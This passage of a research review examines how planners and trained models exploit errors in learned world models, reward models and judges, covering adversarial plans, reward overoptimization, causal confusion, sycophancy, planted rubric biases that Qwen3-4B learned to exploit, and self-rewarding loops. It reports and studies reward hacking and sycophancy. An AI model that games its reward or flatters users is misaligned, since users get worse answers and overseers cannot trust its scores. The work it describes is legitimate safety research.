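Tian and colleagues ran each planner once per problem and, after every iteration, executed its current plan from the same starting point. In the Wall task, an agent has to pass through a door between two rooms. With DINO-WM, a world model built on a pretrained image encoder, CEM's plan solved 56% of 148 problems after 11 iterations, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. Over the first 30 iterations, the predicted cost kept falling, but the true cost rose after the eleventh. With a second world model, LeWM, the success rate fell less, from 68% to 64% when a robot arm had to move a cube and from 80% to 77% in TwoRoom, another navigation task.

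They call a plan *adversarial* if the model predicts that it reaches the goal but it doesn't. A planner's *adversarial rate* is the share of problems that its final plan fails, out of those that its plan solved at some iteration. They measured it for thirteen combinations:

| Task | Planner and world model | Adversarial rate | Final plan failed, out of problems solved at some iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
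| Wall | MPPI with DINO-WM | 68% | 75 of 111 |
| Wall | CEM with DINO-WM | 52% | 64 of 122 |
| Wall | MPPI with JEPA-WM | 32% | 35 of 110 |
| Wall | CEM with JEPA-WM | 14% | 15 of 104 |
| Reacher | CEM with LeWM | 47% | 64 of 137 |
| Cube | MPPI with LeWM | 17% | 25 of 151 |
| Cube | CEM with LeWM | 16% | 25 of 152 |
| PushT | CEM with LeWM | 8% | 15 of 178 |
| PushT | CEM with JEPA-WM | 6% | 3 of 48 |
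| PushT | CEM with DINO-WM | 0% | 0 of 46 |
| TwoRoom | MPPI with LeWM | 7% | 13 of 185 |
| TwoRoom | CEM with LeWM | 7% | 12 of 165 |
| PointMaze | CEM with DINO-WM | 0% | 0 of 50 |

The problem therefore occurs with more than one planner and more than one world model, but it isn't universal. The rate also makes the decline look steeper than it is. With DINO-WM on Wall, CEM solved 122 problems in at least one iteration, but never more than about 83 in the same iteration, so some plans must have succeeded at one iteration and failed at another. The final plans solved 64 fewer problems than the total of 122, but only about 25 fewer than the plans from the best iteration. Replanning hides much of the remaining decline. The standard Wall protocol stops each search after ten iterations and lets the agent plan again, and CEM then solves 88% of the problems by its second plan.

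To see what CEM was selecting for, Tian and colleagues executed 50 candidates from single iterations on Wall. At iteration 10, the difference in true cost between two candidates was on average 85% of the difference in their predicted costs. At iteration 20, it was 44%. These percentages are the same kind of slope as the fraction σ_V²/(σ_V² + σ_X²) in the account of the optimizer's curse, but here the slope falls as the search continues. One likely reason is that the surviving candidates differ less and less in true cost, so error accounts for more of the difference in their predicted costs.

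The world model's own output is little help in identifying bad plans. Tian and colleagues used the *AUROC* to measure how well various scores separate failing plans from successful ones. The AUROC is the probability that a score correctly ranks a randomly chosen pair of one success and one failure, so guessing gives 0.5. The predicted cost reached 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube. The distance from the predicted outcome to the nearest training example did no better than guessing, and the best of several other measures of novelty reached 0.63. Unlike an impossibly high score from predictor B, a very low predicted cost doesn't indicate a bad plan, because a plan that really reaches the goal also has a predicted cost near zero.

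Limiting every action to the range in the training data cut CEM's adversarial rate on Wall from 52% to 37% but left the rate on Cube at 16%. Most of the faulty plans on Cube combined ordinary actions into a sequence that the model mispredicted.

### The round-trip check

A plan contains its actions, which makes it possible to test the predicted outcome against them. Tian and colleagues trained a small network g to look at two consecutive states and estimate the action that led from one to the other. These world models predict one state for every block of five actions, and many different blocks connect the same two states. On TwoRoom, a network could recover the sum of the five actions almost perfectly, but it predicted the individual actions no better than their average. The check therefore compares only sums. For a plan of H blocks,

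$$r(a)=\frac1H\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\big\|g(\hat z_t,\hat z_{t+1})-s(a_t)\big\|^2$$

where s(a_t) is the sum of the actions in block t. The planner adds r(a), suitably scaled, to the predicted cost. A plan scores badly if it asks for large movements while its own predicted states show small ones.

With this penalty, CEM's success rate after 30 iterations rose from 39% to 76% on Wall and from 64% to 79% on Cube, and its adversarial rate on Wall fell from 52% to 10%. On JEPA-WM, a third world model, MPPI's success rate on Wall rose from 56% to 94%. Planning took at most 3.1% longer. The penalty improved all seven planners with adversarial rates of 14% or more, though two of the gains were not statistically significant. It did not significantly improve the other six, and CEM's success rate with JEPA-WM on PushT fell from 67% to 52%, so the penalty is best used only for planners with high adversarial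 rates.

The round-trip check catches predictions that don't fit the planned actions. It would not stop robot A from driving to the unripe tree, because that robot's dynamics model correctly predicts where each action leads. The mistake is in how its reward model scores the fruit.

### The halved positions in the Wall data

The failures on Wall resemble exploitable noise when looked at one by one. The predictions are realistic, no score separates the good plans from the bad, and the failures become more common as the search gets longer. An engineer might reasonably conclude that the world model makes scattered errors and CEM finds them.

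The cause was a single mistake in the training data. In the recorded images, the agent moved two units for every unit of action, but the stored positions showed it moving only one. The world model learned both rates, so its predicted positions changed by only half the distance the agent moved. Its loss on held-out data still looked normal. To cover ten units, a planner that relied on the predicted positions would choose ten units of action, which would move the agent twenty. The faulty plans exploited this error with actions that were too large.

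Tian and colleagues confirmed the diagnosis by fine-tuning the model on corrected positions. CEM's success rate rose from 39% to 82% with positions taken from the simulator, and to 85% with positions read from the images. The adversarial rate fell to 5% and 3%, respectively. Further training alone does not explain these changes, because on 50 problems the same fine-tuning reached only 42% success with the original labels, compared with 84% with corrected labels.

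They also tried a common defence against noise, training four more predictors and penalizing plans on which these and the original disagreed. The success rate was 61%, well below the 76% reached with the round-trip check. The four probably learned from the same faulty positions, in which case they would all have underestimated the movement, and a disagreement penalty cannot detect an error that every predictor makes. The penalty still did better than CEM alone, so the predictors must have differed on some of the faulty plans, perhaps because actions outside the training range affected each of them differently.

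The Wall error, like the errors from biased labels discussed earlier, came from faulty labels, though these recorded movement instead of human judgment. It is not a coherent proxy concept in the full sense, since the planner's target was still the right place. But anyone who knew about the halved positions could have predicted which plans would fail, and one correction removed nearly all of the failures. Errors that look scattered in the planner's results can therefore have a common cause, and collecting more of the same data would not have helped here. The faulty positions occur only in Wall, so they cannot explain the adversarial rates on Reacher and Cube.

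### Search failures and scoring failures

A planner can also fail because it never tried a good plan. Jia and colleagues separated the two cases with a *known-solution probe*. For each failed problem, they took an action sequence known to reach the goal and scored it with the planner's own cost function. If this solution has a lower cost than every candidate the planner evaluated, they call the case a *search failure*, because the planner would have chosen the solution had it found it. If some candidate's cost is as low or lower, they call it a *scoring failure*.

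The experiments applied the probe to PushT, in which a disc pushes a T-shaped block into position; Wall; robot-arm tasks from the Metaworld benchmark; and short reaching and grasping tasks in RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen.

| Environment | World model | Problems | CEM's failures | Search failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | DINO-WM | 96 | 34 | 29 |
| PushT | JEPA-WM | 96 | 28 | 23 |
| Wall | DINO-WM | 64 | 25 | 19 |
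| Metaworld | DINO-WM | 112 | 67 | 0 |
| Metaworld | JEPA-WM | 112 | 85 | 0 |
| RoboCasa | DINO-WM | 90 | 15 | 0 |
| RoboCasa | V-JEPA-2-AC | 90 | 10 | 0 |

Another experiment on PushT supports the probe's labels. Jia and colleagues executed 900 of CEM's candidates for each of 64 practice problems. CEM failed on 20 of the problems, and only three of those had a working plan among the executed candidates. The probe had labeled exactly those three as scoring failures.

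On Metaworld, distance to the goal image separated successful plans from failed ones with an AUROC of 0.94 when measured on the plans' real outcomes, but only 0.54 when measured on their predicted outcomes. The known solutions reached the goal exactly, so their true cost was zero, but the model gave them a typical cost of 0.58, compared with 0.32 for the plans that CEM chose. Within a single task, the predicted cost ranked the success ahead of the failure in only 25% of success-failure pairs, compared with the 50% expected from a random ranking. Many of the failed plans were probably ones that CEM had picked for their low predicted cost, and picking by a faulty score would produce such a reversal.

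More search should help if the problem is in the search, but should mainly lower the predicted cost if the problem is in the scoring. Jia and colleagues tested this by quadrupling the number of candidates per iteration. Before seeing the results, they predicted that the correlation between changes in predicted and real cost would be above 0.2 on PushT and below 0.2 on Metaworld. For the two world models, the correlations were 0.51 and 0.24 on PushT, and −0.10 and −0.02 on Metaworld. PushT successes rose from 62 to 70 with DINO-WM and from 68 to 70 with JEPA-WM. On Metaworld, the larger search lowered the predicted cost in 108 of 112 tasks. Successes there fell from 45 to 43 with DINO-WM and rose from 27 to 34 with JEPA-WM, though that rise could easily be chance.

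The lack of a sharp fall on Metaworld is consistent with light-tailed noise. Increasing the number of candidates from 4,500 to 18,000 raises the limit σ√(2 ln N) on the optimizer's curse by only about 8%. This is a rough guide because CEM's candidates are not independent.

Jia and colleagues also showed that the kind of failure depends on the world model as well as the task. They kept the PushT problems and the planner the same but stored the model's numbers with less precision. With DINO-WM, scoring failures made up 22% of CEM's failures at full precision, 80% at 6 bits per number, and 100% at 3 bits. With JEPA-WM, they made up more than half only once precision fell to 4 bits. Rounding the model's numbers is about as close as these experiments come to adding pure noise to a working predictor.

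When a world model scores plans poorly, ignoring it can work better. For each of 168 new Metaworld tasks, 30 short stretches of recorded demonstrations were retrieved. Executing the average of the 30 without consulting the model solved 127 tasks, while letting the model choose among them solved 84 or 87, depending on the model. Much of averaging's advantage came from placing the robot's hand correctly, and the retrieval used the hand's goal position. When the retrieval used only the starting position, averaging solved 13 tasks.

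On Wall, Jia and colleagues found mostly search failures, while Tian and colleagues found many plans that exploited errors. These findings can both be right, because a long search may replace a rough plan that works with a faulty one that has a lower predicted cost, without ever trying an exact solution whose predicted cost is lower still. The studies also used different problems, and possibly different trained copies of DINO-WM. They agree on PushT, where Tian and colleagues' adversarial rates are 8% or less.

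### What a goal image leaves out

A scoring failure shows that the predicted cost is wrong, but the error could be either scattered or systematic. Both the halved positions on Wall and the rounding errors on PushT can make a bad plan look better than a solution. Jia and colleagues' mathematical analysis assumes that errors are independent, and the probe does not test that assumption.

These designs also cannot produce the orchard's main problem, in which a network learns "red" in place of "ripe", because the goal image fixes what the planner is looking for. The nearest equivalent would be an encoder that represented colour but not ripeness, which would match a picture of ripe fruit to a tree of red unripe fruit. The AUROC of 0.94 on Metaworld makes such a gross mismatch unlikely there, but those tasks are short and the relevant facts are visible in the picture. Tian and colleagues expect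 longer searches to do the same damage with learned reward models, though they did not test any.

### Agents with learned reward and value heads

In TD-MPC2, errors in the critic can greatly affect a plan's score. With a three-step plan and γ = 0.99, for example, the critic's estimate for the final state keeps 97% of its weight in the score.

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TD-M(PC)²*, compared the critic's estimates with the rewards TD-MPC2's actor actually collected over 100 episodes. The critic overestimated by 15% in a task with 4 action dimensions and by 231% in one with 36. In two tasks using a humanoid robot with 61 action dimensions, it overestimated by 746% and 2,159%. The errors did not shrink towards zero with more training.

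Part of this resembles the accumulation that Thrun and Schwartz described. Lin and colleagues add a cause that comes from planning itself. The critic learns to evaluate the actor's choices, but the planner chooses the actions that the agent executes. If the critic overrates an action the actor would take and the planner chooses a different one, the agent never collects the evidence that would correct the critic. In their small example, a planner that starts on the left looks one step ahead, finds a reward of 10 and always takes it. It never visits the overrated state on the right, so the error remains and leads it to the worse outcome when it later starts on that side. An agent that simply followed the critic would have visited that state early and corrected the estimate.

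Training the actor to stay close to actions that the planner had taken greatly reduced the overestimation in all four tasks and more than doubled TD-MPC2's average performance on a set of humanoid tasks.

These results don't quite show that a planner exploits its critic, because a critic that overestimated every state's value by the same amount would not change the ranking of plans. Lin and colleagues measured the average error at the start of an episode, which does not show how much the errors vary between states or how often they change which plan is chosen. They also observed that TD-MPC2's robots made exaggerated movements, which they link to the inflated values, and this is some evidence of exploitation.

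In *Beyond Policy Alignment*, Boyalakuntla, Liu and Boularias (2026) intervene during planning, where exploitation would occur, by lowering the critic's estimate for a state when several critics disagree about it. They caution that disagreement is not a calibrated measure of the critic's error. Compared with Lin and colleagues' agent, this penalty and two changes to training raised the average return from 98 to 387 in a difficult balancing task and from 199 to 466 in a hurdle race, but lowered it from 852 to 658 in a running task. Results on all three tasks varied widely between training runs. Evers and colleagues instead average each plan's score over several dynamics models and several stopping points. With some further changes, their agent matched an earlier one's final performance using 57% fewer steps in the environment. One would expect both improvements if planners had been exploiting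 errors, but a higher return does not show which errors a change removed.

*Dream-MPC* (2026) reports errors in the opposite direction. It tested TD-MPC2's critic on a much stronger agent's actions in a task where a simulated dog runs. A critic trained without planning gave these actions values that were far too low and nearly the same for every episode. Planning during training made the errors much smaller, apparently because the planner's random samples led the agent to try better actions. These results are compatible with those of Lin and colleagues, who tested the critic on its own actor's choices, because a critic can overrate the actions its actor prefers and also underrate better ones that the agent has seldom tried. Planning may reduce the underrating without correcting the overrating.

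A more direct test would apply Tian and colleagues' method to TD-MPC2 by executing its plan after every iteration and comparing the total reward predicted for the plan with the total it earns. Nobody appears to have published such a test. Agents in the Dreamer line would need a different test because they search during training. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) describes one such agent. It learns a reward head from recorded data, then trains its policy on generated trajectories to maximize the predicted reward. It keeps a frozen copy of its earlier policy, learned by imitation, as a guide to normal behaviour.

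*Reward as An Agent for Embodied World Models* (2026) reports the closest thing to a coherent proxy in this literature. It uses reinforcement learning to improve a model that generates videos of robots at work. Some videos received high rewards even though the robot failed at its task, which the paper attributes to systematic blind spots in the reward, such as visual shortcuts and a superficial match with the instructions. But the rewards mostly stayed within a narrow range during training, and the examples are individual cases, so the results do not show how far further optimization would push the generator towards such videos.

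## Studies of language-model reward models

Most of the world-model planners scored plans with a fixed formula, so they provide little evidence about learned concepts of what is good. Language models provide more evidence because engineers train them against learned reward models and can read the answers that score highest.

Best-of-N sampling searches for high-scoring answers when the system responds, while reinforcement learning spreads the search over training. In reinforcement learning, the language model, or policy, writes several answers to a prompt, the training algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely, and the adjusted model writes the next answers. The cross-entropy method similarly draws new plans near its best previous ones.

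*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes how engineers usually train the reward model. Raters compare two answers to the same prompt, and a network learns scores that make their choices likely under the formula that Brown and Young used to rank objects in their mazes. The comparisons show only which of the two answers raters preferred, but search then depends on the scores of answers that may be unlike either of them.

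### The gold-standard experiments

To find out when selection starts to do harm, researchers need the true value of many optimized answers, and human ratings are expensive. In 2022, Gao and colleagues instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true values. They labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one with the higher gold score as better. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these comparisons. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

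The gold score first rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized and the original language model. The curves that fitted best were

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

where α and β are fitted separately for each method. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and the second at d = e^(α/β − 1), so a smaller β means that more optimization is safe. For best-of-N, the divergence is ln N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 5.9 nats for 1,000 samples and 10 nats for 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. That is less of a stretch than it sounds, since d grows by only 30% over this range.

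Larger reward models had a smaller β and reached higher gold scores. More comparisons also helped, but reward models of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000. Using four times as many new comparisons helped substantially, while training four times on the same comparisons made no difference. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence.

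Reinforcement learning moved the language model much further from the original than best-of-N did for a similar gain, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods. Adding a KL penalty had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early.

These experiments used language models of the GPT-3 generation, but the pattern also appears in other language models and in training without a separate reward model. *Direct alignment algorithms* train a language model directly on the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits results from these methods, with quality judged by another language model.

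### Why the curve does not identify the error

Gao and colleagues attribute part of the shortfall in gold reward to regressional Goodhart and the eventual decline mostly to extremal Goodhart. Independent, normally distributed noise could not cause the decline by itself, but heavy-tailed errors, larger errors on bad answers, or a coherent proxy concept could.

A constructed example shows how similar the results can look. Suppose the true values of ordinary answers follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the reward model scores them perfectly. The language model also writes a few bad answers, each with a true value of −1. In the first case, 1% of answers are bad, and the score of each is its true value plus an independent random error with a standard deviation of 4. In the second case, 0.15% of answers are bad because they flatter the reader, and the reward model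 always gives flattery a score of 6. Best-of-N then yields these average true values:

| Answers sampled | Scattered errors | Flattery |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| 10,000 | −1.0 | −1.0 |

Nobody could tell the two reward models apart using these numbers. The predicted scores would help a little here, because they level off at 6 in the second case, but they need not level off for a cue that varies by degree, such as length. Reading the winning answers would be more informative. With 10,000 samples, practically all the winners in the second case flatter the reader, while the winners in the first have nothing in common except that they are bad.

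Gao and colleagues did not identify what their proxies had got wrong, but they suggest length as a possible cue and mention seeing optimized models write very long answers in other experiments. The labels were correct by definition, so the fault lay in what the proxies learned from them. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this setup leaves out a further problem in real systems, where raters' choices may differ from what people actually want.

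### Causal confusion with correct labels

The clearest evidence of which cue a reward model has learned comes from simulated robots, whose reward models also learned from comparisons. A predictor shows *causal confusion* when it relies on a feature that accompanies the real cause of reward in training but does not produce reward itself. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) looked for it in three tasks: reaching a target with a two-jointed arm, feeding a patient with a spoon, and scratching a patient's itch. They generated 52,326 comparisons for each task from its true reward function, so the labels were correct. As a baseline, they trained a second learner on the true reward.

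| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the robot trained on the learned reward scored higher on it than the robot trained on the true reward. In the feeding task, for example, the averages were 277 and 124, respectively. Weak optimization therefore does not explain the failures. By the standard of Jia and colleagues' known-solution probe, which follows the same logic, they are scoring failures.

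The researchers also identified what the reward models had learned. In the feeding data, the spoon almost always approached from in front of the patient's face, so a smaller signed distance from the mouth went with better feeding. The reward model learned to assign higher reward to a smaller signed distance, rather than a smaller absolute distance. Signed distance becomes negative once the spoon passes the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head. In the reaching task, fast joint movement was slightly correlated with reward in the training data, and the robot folded its arm and spun it at high speed.

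Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds greatly improved the reaching robot but did not help with feeding, where the misused input was relevant. Missing inputs also caused failures. When the feeding reward model could not observe the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way, and it succeeded 4% of the time. A robot trained on the true reward also could not observe the food, but it succeeded 99% of the time.

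Tien and colleagues also added several kinds of noise to the labels, such as flipping 10% of them at random. The robots' performance fell sharply while the reward models' test accuracy stayed high. Random label mistakes can therefore cause systematic errors in the predictor, by weakening the evidence against a misleading cue enough for the network to rely on it.

These failures came from correct but ambiguous labels, and the robots pursued the cue in new situations, seeking out states that the training data hardly covered. The tasks stayed the same, unlike in CoinRun, where the researchers moved the coin. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) also treats CoinRun as a related result of learning from accidental correlations.

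### Length

Length is a likely cue in language models because longer answers often contain more information. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an early study of the problem, *A Long Way to Go* (2023), for the finding that longer answers are over-represented among those raters chose. The labels may be biased, if raters favour length for its own sake, or merely ambiguous, if the longer answers were better. Both probably occur. Work cited in *Reward Bias Substitution* found that making reward models less sensitive to length more than doubled their errors on prompts for which people wanted the longer answer.

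In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested whether length influenced the scores of five reward models, including one that led a public ranking. They collected correct solutions to school mathematics problems, averaging 171 words, and incorrect ones, averaging 184. A language model then expanded each correct solution, to an average of 477 words. If length had no influence, a reward model would rank the expanded correct solution above the incorrect one as often as it ranked the original correct solution above it.

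An older model based on the DeBERTa network performed at chance on the short solutions but usually ranked the long correct ones above the incorrect ones, so it was rewarding length more than correctness. Several newer models had the opposite fault and sometimes scored a short wrong solution above a long correct one. Their developers had trained them on data selected to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues think this overcorrected. In 2026, length was still a consistent cue, but whether it raised or lowered the score varied between reward models.

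Reward models can also use a stock phrase as a cue. When Fein and colleagues began correct answers with an admission of uncertainty, the models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average.

Fein and colleagues did not train language models against these reward models, so their results do not show whether a policy would learn to produce the cues. The 2024 work on direct alignment algorithms provides some evidence that policies do so for length. Smaller models, and models that training had changed less, relied on length more. Correcting for length during training did not remove overoptimization and may have made it worse, so length explains at most part of it.

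This can also happen without human raters. Some engineers now use a language model as a judge to score answers against a *rubric*, a written list of criteria. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites an experiment in which answers grew longer when a model was trained on such scores. Criteria that reward an answer for including something carried 90.2% of the weight, and longer answers met more of them.

### Agreement with the user

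*Sycophancy* is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in all five AI assistants they tested. In human preference data, they found that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. These preferences are evidence of biased labels. The researchers also found that optimizing against a reward model sometimes made answers less truthful.

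Fein and colleagues tested how strong the cue was in newer reward models. They took questions that each model had ranked correctly, added a user's suggested answer to the prompt, and recorded how often the model scored the suggestion highest.

| Reward model | Agreed with a wrong suggestion | Agreed with a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
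| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |

The models in the first two rows have similar error rates, but their errors probably have different causes. The AllenAI model almost always followed a correct suggestion and followed a wrong one more than half the time, as one would expect if agreement itself raised the score. The DeBERTa model agreed with correct suggestions only 60% of the time, although it had answered all of these questions correctly without a suggestion. Some of those correct answers were probably luck, so a good deal of its error may be noise.

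Later work has weakened the claim that raters taught language models to be sycophantic. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that, in three preference datasets, preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average. But ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that most of the earlier evidence is observational and does not separate the effect of the learned reward from that of the optimization method.

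Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models after each stage of training to see when sycophancy appears. They measured how often a model gave up a correct answer under pressure, echoed the user's opinions, or was overly affirming in personal advice. Before any preference training, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed after it. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The largest late increase, 11.7 points in how often one model echoed the user's opinions, came from a further stage of reinforcement learning that used checkable rewards instead of preferences.

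This is good evidence that a policy can become sycophantic without learning it from a reward model, but it doesn't rule out a role for reward models. The three models have only 3 to 8 billion parameters, and their preference training used direct alignment methods, so they weren't optimized against a separate reward model. Yang and colleagues also point out that much of the earlier training data came from larger models that had themselves gone through preference training.

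Agreement with the user is therefore a consistent cue in reward models, and biased labels probably contributed to this. Language models also agree with users on questions they never saw in training. The evidence that the reward models' cue causes this agreement is weaker, because much of that behaviour was in place before preference training began.

### Biases planted in a judge

Researchers can establish that link by adding the bias themselves. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, did this with a language model that judged answers against a rubric. (They are not the team that trained the Go adversaries.) A second judge looked for one chosen feature, and the reward was

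$$J_{\text{biased}}=J_{\text{clean}}+0.5\,b$$

where b is 1 if the answer had the feature and 0 if not. The four features were particular words (lexical), phrases of blessing or reassurance (tone), praise of the answer itself, and a rigid three-part format. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, with each bias on two datasets: VerInstruct, which tests instruction following, and HealthBench, which contains medical questions.

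The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight runs. The table gives the training step at which exploitation began, which is when the gap between the biased and clean rewards and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature had both passed set thresholds. An odds ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in good answers than in bad ones during the first 60 steps.

| Dataset | Planted bias | Exploitation began at step | Early odds ratio |
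|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | tone | 68 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | lexical | 91 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | lexical | 116 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | format | 301 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |
| VerInstruct | tone | never | – |
| HealthBench | format | never | – |

Wang and colleagues hypothesize that the two remaining biases were not exploited because the behaviours were too rare. Few people end a reply to a formatting instruction with a blessing, and a policy cannot learn that a behaviour earns reward if it never tries it. The researchers allow that longer training might have led to exploitation in these runs too.

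Among the other six runs, a bias took longer to emerge when the feature was more common in bad answers. Wang and colleagues argue that this is because ordinary training discourages such a feature before the bonus can make it common. The sample is small, but the order holds within each dataset.

Once discovered, a bias seemed to spread faster the more easily the policy could produce the feature. When asked directly, Qwen3-4B produced the rigid format in 66% of attempts and the other features in at least 95%. The format bias also spread most slowly, and changing the size of the bonus barely changed how fast it spread.

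Models that exploited a biased reward scored lower than models trained with the clean reward. On HealthBench, the untrained model scored 42.8, the model trained with the clean reward scored 47.4, and the model trained with the self-praise bonus scored 36.1. On an instruction-following test, the three models that had exploited a bias on VerInstruct scored between 23.7 and 27.3, compared with 33.3 after clean training.

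In this experiment the reward was biased, and the policy learned to pursue a cue the researchers could name in advance. The evidence covers new answers within each training task. The tests on other benchmarks measured general quality, so they don't show whether a model trained to praise itself on medical questions also does so elsewhere. The experiment does show that a coherent flaw in an evaluator can stay hidden throughout a training run, much as a planner with a small search budget would miss a rare route to the unripe tree.

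### Rewards that a model gives itself

In *self-rewarding* training, a language model produces its own reward signal. It might answer a question many times and reward the answers that agree with the majority. Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, measured the resulting errors in three ways, using problems with known answers. For G answers with rewards r_i and correct rewards r_i*, the size of the error is

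$$\rho_{\text{noise}}=\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}|r_i-r_i^*|$$

A second measure shows how closely the reward follows the policy's own votes. A third compares the ratio of under-rewarding to over-rewarding with the ratio that random mistakes would produce.

Suppose a model answers a question eight times, giving the same wrong answer five times, the right answer twice and another wrong answer once. Majority voting gives the five matching answers a reward of 1 and the rest 0, so seven of the eight rewards are wrong and ρ_noise is 0.875. If each answer instead earns the fraction of votes it received, ρ_noise falls to about 0.59. Majority voting reinforces a mistake more strongly when the model is more confident in it.

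Despite its name, ρ_noise counts every error, including consistent ones. To separate the effects of different kinds of error, Tan and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on arithmetic problems and corrupted the correct rewards in controlled ways. Flipping more rewards at random slowed learning and lowered final accuracy, and enough flips made training collapse. For the same total error, rewarding wrong answers did more damage than failing to reward right ones. Making the reward follow the policy's own majority vote helped when the majority was right and hurt when it was wrong.

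Ordinary self-rewarding training showed the harmful combination. Errors accumulated, they shifted towards over-rewarding, and accuracy stopped improving. (Replacing the single model with several reduced all three measures.)

This flaw is closer to biased labels than to ambiguity, because the model is trained on labels it generates itself, and some of them are wrong. It also resembles the value function's accumulated optimism, since both learners' own estimates enter their training targets. The policy is optimized to agree with itself, which is a consistent aim but doesn't correspond to a feature of the problems. Predicting which mistake training will reinforce on a new question would require sampling the model's answers to it.

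## Looking inside predictors to tell the two cases apart

Errors that look scattered may still follow a pattern that people do not perceive. The dispute over adversarial examples is about how often this happens.

### Bugs or features

A slightly altered picture may still look like a dog to everyone while a network labels it a cat. Researchers had tended to regard such errors as quirks of the network. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that many of them come from real patterns in the data. Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes:

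1. Train an ordinary classifier.
2. Alter each training picture slightly until the classifier assigns it to another class, chosen by a fixed rule. Every dog might become a "cat", for example.
3. Label the altered picture with its new class. To a person, all the labels now look wrong.
4. Train a second classifier on these pictures, then test it on ordinary pictures with correct labels.

The second classifier labeled 43.7% of the ordinary pictures correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% after normal training. The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in ordinary pictures of cats. If they had been meaningless quirks of the first network, the second classifier would have learned nothing about real cats from them. Nor could it have learned from what people see, because it would then have called dogs cats and got nearly every test picture wrong.

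Ilyas and colleagues call such patterns *non-robust features*. Let f(x) be a number computed from picture x, and let y be +1 or −1 depending on its class. The feature f is useful if the first of these averages is positive, and robust if the second is positive too:

$$E[\,y\,f(x)\,]\qquad\text{and}\qquad E\Big[\min_{\delta}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]$$

where δ ranges over all permitted small changes. A non-robust feature is useful on natural pictures, but a small change can reverse what it indicates. Red paint would do the same to redness in the orchard, but an engineer can see red. A predictor that relies on a non-robust feature tracks something unintended and does so consistently, so it has a coherent proxy concept, even though its errors would look like noise to anyone who examined the winning plans.

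Part of the effect has a simpler explanation. When the researchers instead chose each new class at random, the second classifier reached 63.3% accuracy. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, showed that faint traces of ordinary, visible features could account for at least 23.5 points of the 88% accuracy in a random version of the experiment. These traces explain less of the result with the fixed rule, because there the visible content of each picture points to the wrong class.

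Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that the other kind of error also exists. He trained ten extra classifiers from different random starting weights, then searched for alterations that made a target classifier f answer "cat" while the other ten still answered "dog". The search minimized

$$L(f,x,\text{cat})+\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}L(f_i,x,\text{dog})$$

where L is small when a classifier confidently gives the stated answer. The resulting alterations fooled the target 98.6% of the time but had the same effect on a newly trained classifier only 0.8% of the time. For alterations found in the usual way, the figures were 99.6% and 52.1%. When Nakkiran repeated the retraining experiment with his own alterations, the second classifier labeled just 2.5% of ordinary pictures correctly. It gave 75.9% of them the label that the fixed rule assigned to their visible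 content, so it had learned "dogs are cats" and nothing about cats.

He also produced fragile classifiers from data with no hidden patterns. The pictures were all black or all white, with slight random variation in the pixels, and 10% of the labels were wrong. A simple rule could tell the two classes apart even after changes of 0.9 in every pixel. But a network trained until it fitted nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones, gave a different answer on almost every test picture after changes of only 0.01. The same network was robust after a single pass through the data. Occasional mistakes by tired raters could do similar damage to a reward model if engineers train it for too long, though this experiment did not test one.

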